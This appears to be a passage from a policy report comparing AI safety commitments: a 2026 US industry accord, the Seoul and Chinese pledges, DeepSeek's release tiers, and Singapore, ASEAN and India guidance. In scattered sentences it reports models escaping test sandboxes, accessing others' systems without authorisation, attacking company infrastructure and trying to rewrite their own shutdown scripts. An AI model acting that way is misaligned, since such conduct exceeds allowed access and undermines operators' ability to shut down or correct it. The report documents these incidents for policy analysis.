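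According to Duball, Trump justified relying on what he called "tremendous self-policing" by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. This is hard to reconcile with the Accord's third layer, which asks an outsider to do something quite similar. Trump expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers. The omission is significant because a deception case is probably the most direct way for the federal government to punish a company for a false public promise.

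The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is the nearest thing to an enforcer. It began work in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored the warning.

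### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 6 companies |
| Main safety measure | Red-teaming before release | Controls during training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Test systems and report flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Alignment | No promise | Companies monitor it |
| Board of directors | No promise | Independent committee |
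| Cooperation | Information sharing with companies, governments and researchers | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Model weights | Protection against theft | No promise |
| Labelling of AI content | Sound and pictures | No promise |
| Reports to the public | For significant new models | No promise |
| Bias and privacy | Research | No promise |
| Society's problems | Work on cancer, climate change and others | No promise |

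The extension to training is an improvement because models can cause harm before release. In 2023 the White House and the companies thought danger began when a product reached the public, so they put the tests just before release. Mascellino reports four cases in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other people's systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents happened during the tests, or at least before release, so a promise to test more would not have prevented them, though a promise to monitor models during training might have.

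The outsider's task also changed from testing a product to auditing a process. A red-teamer in 2023 would try to get a model to explain how to culture a dangerous microbe, while an auditor under the Accord would check whether the company's safeguards against this are effective. An audit can find a weakness that affects every future model, but a company with good procedures and a dangerous model can still pass. Ideally a company would have both red-teaming and audits. The Accord allows for an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, who might well test the models directly, but this is up to the company.

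The public mainly lost information. In 2023, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of directors, and the companies did not promise to publish any of them. The stated purpose of the four layers is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but people who never see an audit have to rely on the company's own account of the result, more or less as they did before.

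Some of the dropped promises have moved elsewhere. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note on an order Trump issued in mid-2026, describes the order's voluntary framework as a continuation of the 2023 promise to test models before release, now with an emphasis on cybersecurity and national security. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

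Neither the Accord nor, in Skadden's description, the order continues the work on bias, discrimination and labelling. This is probably more because the president changed than because anyone found that the problems had gone away.

Eleven of the 16 companies that signed between 2023 and 2024 are missing from the Accord. This hardly matters for Adobe or Salesforce, since neither trains frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon are more surprising absences, because both develop large models and signed in the first round. Musk's company is the only newcomer.

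### How supporters and critics judged the Accord

Zuckerberg gave the fullest defence. As quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he called the Accord "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to". That is a fair point, because the six companies compete fiercely and disagree about how dangerous their products are, so any text they would all sign was going to be modest. Pichai called the occasion "historic and consequential". Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation, and said the developers were "moving together as one".

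They were not entirely united. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, also called the Accord "a start", but added that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If he does, the administration and at least one signatory understand the Accord differently.

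Critics objected mostly to the lack of enforcement. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, takes its headline from one critic's verdict. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. He is right that the Accord does nothing about the race. A company that spends an extra month on its controls still loses a month to rivals that no regulator requires to wait.

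"The only way" is harder to defend, because laws were not available that September. Trump opposed them and Congress could not agree. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force. At least for the moment, the realistic alternative to the Accord was no federal measure at all. It is unclear whether the Accord makes a later law less likely, and its text can support either answer. A future Congress could quote the signatories' statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A company could also point to its auditors and its board committee as proof that no law is necessary.

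In her criticism, Deutscher points out that the companies had already put several of the practices in place, and that existing controls had not always worked. The model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. This weakens the case for the first layer, since a company that already has controls adds little by promising to have them, but it strengthens the case for the other three, which are all ways to find out whether the controls work.

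### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force met with all six signatories, and the White House announced five deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full.

By 31 December 2026, each company should:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
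- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, it should:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance

The Accord's deadlines make it much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had nothing as specific. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed a deadline it agreed to less than a month earlier.

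The order of the steps is strange, though. The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, so at first some of them may have little to measure a company against. The board committees' deadline is the same day as the standards', so their first reviews could easily consist of reading a document that staff finished that week. The committees' deadline is also softer than the others. The White House said each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

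The standards are "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, there may be six different minimums by February, and an auditor who finds that a company meets its own minimum will not have shown that the minimum is high enough. Another gap, which Stan notes, is that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire one on 31 December, as promised, and still be waiting for the first audit a year later.

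## How do the promises of Chinese companies compare with those made at the Seoul summit?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies repeated the eight promises that the White House had obtained in 2023. They added a promise to set limits on risk in advance and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed their own pledge. Its clauses on testing, staff and transparency resemble the Seoul text, and those on data and computer systems are more detailed, but it contains no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high.

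### Who signed in Seoul

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed.

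The four later signatories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025. Safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which MLex noted would begin the following Monday, so on a literal reading of the text, the new signatories had a weekend to write theirs.

### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Suppose a company is training a model that may be able to break into computer networks on its own. Under the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, it would do roughly this:

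1. Set a threshold for intolerable risk. The company might choose the ability to take over a typical hospital's network with no human help. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its own government where appropriate, and explain its choice with examples. Someone also has to be able to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.
2. Assess the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company should monitor how close the model is to the threshold as well as whether it has crossed it.
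3. Reduce the risk, for instance by training the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, and by guarding the unreleased weights against thieves.
4. Estimate the risk that remains, and continue only if it is below the threshold.
5. If no safeguard brings the risk down far enough, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last two steps have no counterpart in the American promises of 2023. But the company itself sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publishes its reasons, so a company whose model is about to cross a threshold could move the threshold and explain why.

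In the UK government's press release, Zeng Yi, who sat on China's national expert committee and drafted the Beijing principles, called for "interoperable" thresholds. Without them, one company might hold back a model because it is too good at hacking, while another considers the same abilities acceptable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

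### Six commitments from 17 Chinese companies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, announced the Chinese pledge. It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the Alliance's secretary-general. CAICT therefore helps to recruit the companies, follow up on their promises and advise the government.

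The signatories were a mixed group:

- four developers of large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- five internet and finance companies: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent, and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance
- four older AI specialists: Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
- Huawei, the security company 360, China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

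(Readers who look up the English text may not recognise all of them. It gives the companies' legal names, some in literal translation, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything".)

Of the nine leading Chinese developers in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), all but Moonshot AI and StepFun signed, directly or through a subsidiary.

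The companies made six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's text:

1. Organisation. Each company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team, and manages risks from development through to deployment.
2. Testing. Specialists red-team each model before its release or update. For large models they concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
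3. Data security. The company looks for poisoned training data, encrypts the data that its services handle, and limits access to business secrets and users' files.
4. Infrastructure security. The company monitors the hardware and software that its AI runs on, and carries out regular penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. It also prepares a plan for incidents, with clear responsibilities.
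5. Transparency. The company discloses how it manages safety, and tells the public what its models can do, where they are suitable, and what their limits and risks are.
6. Research. The company studies the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and in robots.

### The two texts side by side

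| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| People in charge | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Risk above the limit | Reduce it, or do not develop or deploy | No promise to stop |
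| Time of testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before each release or update |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results, as appropriate | No promise |
| Outside reports of flaws | Encourage them | No promise |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | No specific promise |
| Training data and users' data | No promise | Detect poisoning, encrypt data, control access |
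| Computer systems | Invest in cybersecurity | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident plan |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| AI-generated sound and pictures | Help users to recognise them | No promise |
| Public information | A safety framework by February 2025, and reports on models | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
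| Agents and robots | No specific promise | Research on their risks |

The Chinese signatories promised to "clearly outline" how they identify and reduce risks, but they did not promise to hold back a model that falls below a minimum standard. In computer security, a baseline is usually such a standard, for example that every server requires a password. An AI company might similarly require a model to refuse at least 98 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A careful company would hold back a model that refused only 60, but under the Chinese promise a company could describe its plan for improving the refusals and release the model in the meantime.

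Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission. A crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had done lasting damage, and China's government wanted to show that it was now embracing AI. Red lines might have looked too restrictive.

The Chinese pledge covers more than the Seoul text. Megvii would have to red-team its facial recognition software before every update, whereas the Seoul text would not cover that software at all. Testing updates matters because a change that makes a chatbot more helpful can also make it easier to misuse. However, the Chinese list of priorities points to rather ordinary tests. A tester working from it would check whether a medical model recommends the wrong dose, but might never check whether a model would help with a weapon. The Seoul text directs companies to "severe" risks, though it doesn't list any either.

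In their security clauses, the Chinese companies promised to protect training data, customers' files and servers, while the Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff. The difference probably comes partly from how the companies do business, since several of the Chinese signatories publish their weights for anyone to download, which removes the need to steal them. Weights still need protection before release, and permanently if the company decides that a model is too dangerous to publish.

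The Chinese commitments include a clause on open-source models, while the Seoul text has no separate clause for open release. The Chinese clause is short but could be important, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. However, the companies promised only "appropriate" measures and did not say what those might be.

The Seoul signatories gave outsiders a larger role on paper than the Chinese companies did. They promised to consider the results of external evaluations where appropriate, and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but should still share it with trusted actors such as their governments. The Chinese companies accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" but did not name an evaluator.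 In practice, however, CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025 of how companies carry out the Chinese pledge, a task the Seoul text assigns to nobody.

### What the 2025 Framework changed

Yu Xiaohui and representatives of several other institutions presented a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It has seven commitments instead of six. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

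Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, points out in its *Special Edition* (2025) that the first five commitments did not change. Under the seventh, which is new, companies should take part in international discussions of AI safety, share their experience of finding and controlling risks, and help to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI skills. This commits companies to talk, so a company could meet it by sending someone to a conference.

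The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the drafters did not define these risks. Yu was more specific at the same event, warning that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

The Framework also omits the companies' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the pledge's only explicit reference to AI escaping human control. The new wording is about people who abuse AI. The Framework puts more emphasis on frontier risks in general, and its promise to prevent them could still cover loss of control. But the omission is odd, since agents were about to become much more common.

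CAICT published the Framework in Chinese and English, and the wording sometimes differs. The English version refers to "realistic" baselines, while the Chinese refers to baselines that fit "actual needs" (*shiji xuqiu*, 实际需求), which leaves the company even more room to decide what it needs. The English version also describes self-discipline as a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers to the trust of society. The drafters apparently wrote the English version for foreign readers and the Chinese version for Chinese readers.

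### Have companies signed the Framework?

It is unclear whether any company has signed the new text itself. Members of CnAISDA launched it, and the version CnAISDA published has no list of companies. Concordia AI found five new names on a website that CAICT and the Alliance had set up: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. With the original 17, that makes 22 companies.

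AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), by contrast, reports that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. This would be a bad sign if CAICT had asked DeepSeek to sign again and DeepSeek had refused. But CAICT may have kept the 2024 signatures and treated the Framework as a plan for its next steps. It announced that it would work with "the signing companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing, which fits this explanation better. Until CAICT publishes a separate list of signatories for the Framework, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it changed its mind.

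The same website summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about any particular company.

### What followed in 2026

Agents and loss of control soon returned to Chinese documents. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its model safety tests that paid much more attention to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, at the World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping made his first known reference specifically to the loss of control of AI. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September by the Chinese standards committee TC260, includes a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on managing agent risks. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and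 control.

CAICT then led 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in a separate pledge on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Four cover trust, security, governance and user protection, and the other four cover connecting agents to each other, making them compatible, spreading their use in industry and widening access. None of the eight, as ChinaTechNews summarises them, limits what an agent may be able to do.

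DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how DeepSeek sorts a new model into one of three tiers in each area:

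- L1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek may host it and release its weights once it has passed the usual safety assessment.
- L2: the model matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the leading models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek analyses how close it is to the company's red lines, applies strict safeguards and needs approval from its ethics committee to release the weights.
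- L3: the model matches or beats those leading models. DeepSeek releases the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

DeepSeek does not proceed with a release if the risk is unacceptable. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise, though DeepSeek never joined them. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, but they come from DeepSeek's own departments, with outside experts only when necessary.

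DeepSeek also addresses the problem of open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model needs one approval for the company's own service and another for the release of its weights. Before openly releasing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that run on its servers, because users who download the weights don't get those filters. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

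A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors release. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model drops from L2 to L1 in that area and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is defensible, since criminals could already download the rival's model and would gain little from DeepSeek's. But if several companies reason this way, each can follow the least careful one without deciding how much danger is too much. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to prevent that, and they would do so better if they also applied in full to L1.

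### Are Chinese and foreign companies converging?

A month after the Chinese pledge came out, Singer argued that it showed convergence with the Seoul commitments. He found similar promises in both texts, some in identical words, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. He also saw a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. A domestic pledge might likewise prepare Chinese companies to sign an international one after Seoul.

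MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments ten days after Singer's article, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, still listed only four additions to the original 16 signatories that December, and none of the twelve safety frameworks it lists came from a Chinese company.

The shared wording is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups promised to red-team their models, to publish their models' abilities and limitations, and to use AI to help solve society's greatest problems, but these promises were already in the White House list of 2023, which the Seoul signatories had repeated. The Seoul commitments mainly added the thresholds and the promise to stop, and the Chinese text differs most on these two points. The Chinese companies' 2024 promises were therefore closer to the American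 promises of 2023 than to the Seoul commitments.

Sceptics also argue that China puts growth before safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government had probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority was promoting innovation. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mostly on relations with other countries. Even the standards committee's 2026 framework, which warns about self-improving AI, calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). None of this is unique to China, however. The American signatories of the 2026 Accord are also competing for customers, and none of the Accord's four layers of controls sets a limit at which a company must stop.

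Companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence of convergence than the commitments they signed in 2024. MiniMax, which signed both sets of commitments, found that its new M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. A Seoul-style framework would have the same result. But unless MiniMax has published its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether M4 crossed a threshold set in advance or managers decided on the restrictions after seeing the results.

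In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a plausible explanation for the change. Decision-makers regarded the models' own safety as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind, but this changed as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, Chinese developers are adopting similar safeguards largely because they now have similar problems, and the pledges may have played only a small part. DeepSeek's policy fits this view, since ChinaTechNews reports that it refers to red lines from a technical framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, however, finds it unclear whether Xi's remarks on loss of control reflect the same worries about alignment that researchers abroad have.

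The remaining gap is that the Seoul signatories promised, in the extreme case, not to develop a dangerous model at all, whereas the Chinese restrictions of late 2026 apply to models that already exist. Liu reports that OpenAI had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's rule, in Liu's account, covers what the company releases, so DeepSeek could decide that a model is too dangerous to publish and still train a stronger one.

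## What do statements from Singapore, ASEAN and India ask for?

The companies behind the American, Seoul and Chinese pledges mostly build AI themselves, while most firms that use AI in Southeast Asia and India get it from others, often abroad. Singapore wrote its first guidance mainly for these deployers, and in 2024 ASEAN adopted the structure of that guidance for the ten countries that were then its members. In 2025 an Indian expert committee also addressed developers, but it wanted existing regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

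### Singapore's four areas

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released its voluntary framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed a year later with examples from real companies. The commission did not want to write yet another set of ethical principles. It took two common ones, that decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair and that AI should be human-centric, and tried to turn them into things a company can do. Its advice covers four areas:

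- Internal governance. The company decides who is responsible for each stage of using AI, and its directors support the work. Mastercard, one of the examples, gives every proposed AI project a risk score. A council that includes the heads of data, privacy and information security reviews the high-risk projects.
- Human involvement. The company chooses how closely people supervise the system's decisions.
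- Operations. The company looks after its data and its models. The second edition added measures for robustness, reproducibility and auditability.
- Communication. The company decides how much to tell customers and others about its AI, and gives them a way to respond. Employees who answer customers' questions should know the system's limits.

Mastercard projects that are initially scored as low-risk go ahead without a review by the council, so if the person who fills in the form underestimates a risk, the council may never hear of the project.

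The framework is for organisations that deploy AI "at scale". The commission excluded organisations whose ordinary commercial software gained AI features through an update. A small accountancy firm whose email program adds an AI assistant therefore gets no advice, although this is probably now one of the most common ways for small firms to start using AI.

### How much human oversight?

The commission distinguished three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person makes each decision. With a human over the loop (the European experts' "on the loop"), a person supervises and can take control. With a human out of the loop, which the European experts did not allow for, the system decides alone and nobody can override it.

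To choose between them, a company judges how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how probable it is. Suppose a bank buys software that looks for money laundering. It checks 50,000 transfers a day and flags 200, of which 190 turn out to be innocent. Under PDPC's method, the bank might reason like this:

1. State the purpose. The bank wants its staff to spend less time reading harmless transfers.
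2. Define the harm. An innocent customer might wait two days for money that she needs for her rent.
3. Judge the severity. It is low if the software only puts the transfer on a list for staff to read, and high if the software freezes the customer's account.
4. Estimate the probability. The software wrongly flags fewer than 4 transfers in 1,000, which seems low. But of the transfers it flags, 95 per cent are innocent, which seems very high.
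5. Consider other factors, such as whether the bank can undo the harm and whether human involvement is practical. At three minutes each, the 200 flagged transfers take ten hours a day, so two employees can read them all. Nobody could read all 50,000.
6. Choose. The bank might let the software pass unflagged transfers by itself, but require an employee to confirm every freeze.
7. Repeat the assessment regularly.

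DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the same matrix for its own anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop, Computer Weekly reports.

The fourth step is the weak point because PDPC lets each organisation work out probability in its own way, so the bank can reach either answer without breaking any rule. A bank that wanted to save on staff would prefer the first figure. The definition of harm is also narrow, because the matrix counts only harm to the person a decision is about. If the software misses a fraudster's transfer, harm to the fraudster's victims does not count towards probability or severity. The bank can still consider the victims, since PDPC says probability and severity are not the only factors.

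In PDPC's worked example, an online shop recommends food. This is an easy case because a bad recommendation does little harm, so no human needs to be involved. Rare but severe errors are the hardest case. Even a human in the loop might not help much, because an employee who has confirmed the software's correct answer 999 times may well confirm the thousandth without reading it. The commission was firmer about safety-critical systems, where it wanted a person to be able to take control, and a safe shutdown if human control is impossible.

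Singapore has since asked more of developers. Its 2024 framework for generative AI suggests that they disclose their data, test results and known risks in a standard form, like a food label, which deployers could use to compare models before buying one. A January 2026 framework for agents recommends limiting in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and setting the points at which a person must approve its actions. The bank could do both without changing the agent's underlying model.

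### From one country to ten

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The four parts of its governance framework have the same headings as PDPC's four areas, including the phrase "AI-augmented decision-making". ASEAN (2024) lists seven principles before these four parts: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

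The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the light touch partly to large differences between member states in digital readiness and institutional capacity. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, in the National Law Review, consider guidance a healthy balance for a region where many markets are still at an early stage. The council and the law firm both speak for businesses that would have to obey any regulation, but the argument about capacity is sound, because a government without trained inspectors cannot enforce a complicated AI law.

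Companies in the same country may also lack data scientists, which would make it hard for them to estimate the probability of harm. ASEAN partly anticipated this problem. Its recommendations to governments include financial support and training for businesses, and a regional working group on AI governance, according to BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024).

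Each state still decides whether to legislate and who supervises companies. Vietnam, for example, passed its own AI law in December 2025. Companies also have to judge what counts as harm in each country. PDPC had already pointed out that an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country and not in another, so a company operating across the region might need a human reviewer for the same advertising system in some countries but not others.

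In January 2025 the ministers published an extension on generative AI. The original guide already covered six risks of the technology, including factual errors, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) reports that the extension adds frontier and systemic risks from more advanced models, which were not yet widely used in the region.

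The extension also has a different audience, because ASEAN (2025) makes policy recommendations to governments instead of giving companies a procedure to follow. The recommendations cover security, content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from), and research on safety and alignment. Addressing governments makes sense because a company that only uses AI, such as a bank that rents a chatbot, is in no position to do alignment research. Like the original guide, the extension is not binding.

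### India: existing law first

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a drafting committee in July 2025. Its head was Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to the news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The result was the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released on 5 November. The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank:

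1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first. Humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible".
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should be able to detect anomalies and give early warnings.

The committee's third principle is unusual because it puts responsible innovation before "cautionary restraint", "all other things being equal". Read strictly, it applies only when the options are otherwise equal, so it would not apply if a hospital's new software carried a danger that the old procedure did not. In practice it will probably encourage regulators to let doubtful products through, especially since the committee also advises them to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes".

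The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection and crime, already cover many of the risks. For example, the financial regulator can deal with a lender whose software unfairly refuses loans. To fill some gaps, the committee suggested that copyright law might have to change to allow companies to train large models, and that the rules for digital platforms should describe more clearly what each party does in supplying AI. It also said that liability should depend on a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took proper care.

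A proposed AI Governance Group would bring ministries and regulators together to coordinate this work, with advice from a proposed Technology and Policy Expert Committee. India's existing AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and test systems. Each sector's regulator would still handle enforcement. If the institute found a serious fault in a general-purpose model, it might therefore have to persuade the banking, health and telecoms regulators separately to act on it.

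The government has described the guidelines more strictly than the committee did. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in December that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The committee wrote only that additional obligations "may apply" in specific contexts, such as sensitive applications or the protection of vulnerable groups. A hospital unsure whether it may use a risky system has to consult its regulator.

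The committee asks companies to comply with Indian law, adopt voluntary frameworks, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. Some of these measures could later become compulsory. The committee's plan starts with voluntary commitments, then adds common standards, an incident-reporting system and amendments to existing laws. It leaves new laws for the long term.

It also calls for the national risk assessment to reflect "real-world evidence of harm". This works well for frequent faults, such as biased loan decisions, but badly for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first evidence of harm could be an epidemic.

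### What companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth of the global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. On 19 February a group of companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names eleven of them, while Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count thirteen. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They made two promises:

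- To publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.
- To improve the way they test AI in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes that this includes work on datasets and benchmarks, with "flexibility" in the choice of methods.

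The first promise will be easy to check in 2027. The second has no list of languages and no minimum score, so a company could keep it by introducing a test in Telugu, even if it fails that test. Neither promise sets a limit on risk, which the Seoul commitments did. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks.

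The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but none of this had reached the official outcome.

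The governments' declaration is equally mild. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the declaration of the first summit. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They did not ask companies to adopt any particular measure or to report on the ones they already had.

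This probably helped to attract support. The official list has 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, although press reports give slightly different totals. China and Russia are on it, and so is the United States, which had refused to endorse the previous summit's statement in Paris. Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore are the only ASEAN members on the list.

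Michael Kratsios, who represented the White House in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI altogether. MeriTalk reports that he preferred rules for each sector and use, which is close to what India's committee had recommended. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American endorsement as a bad sign. She calls the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

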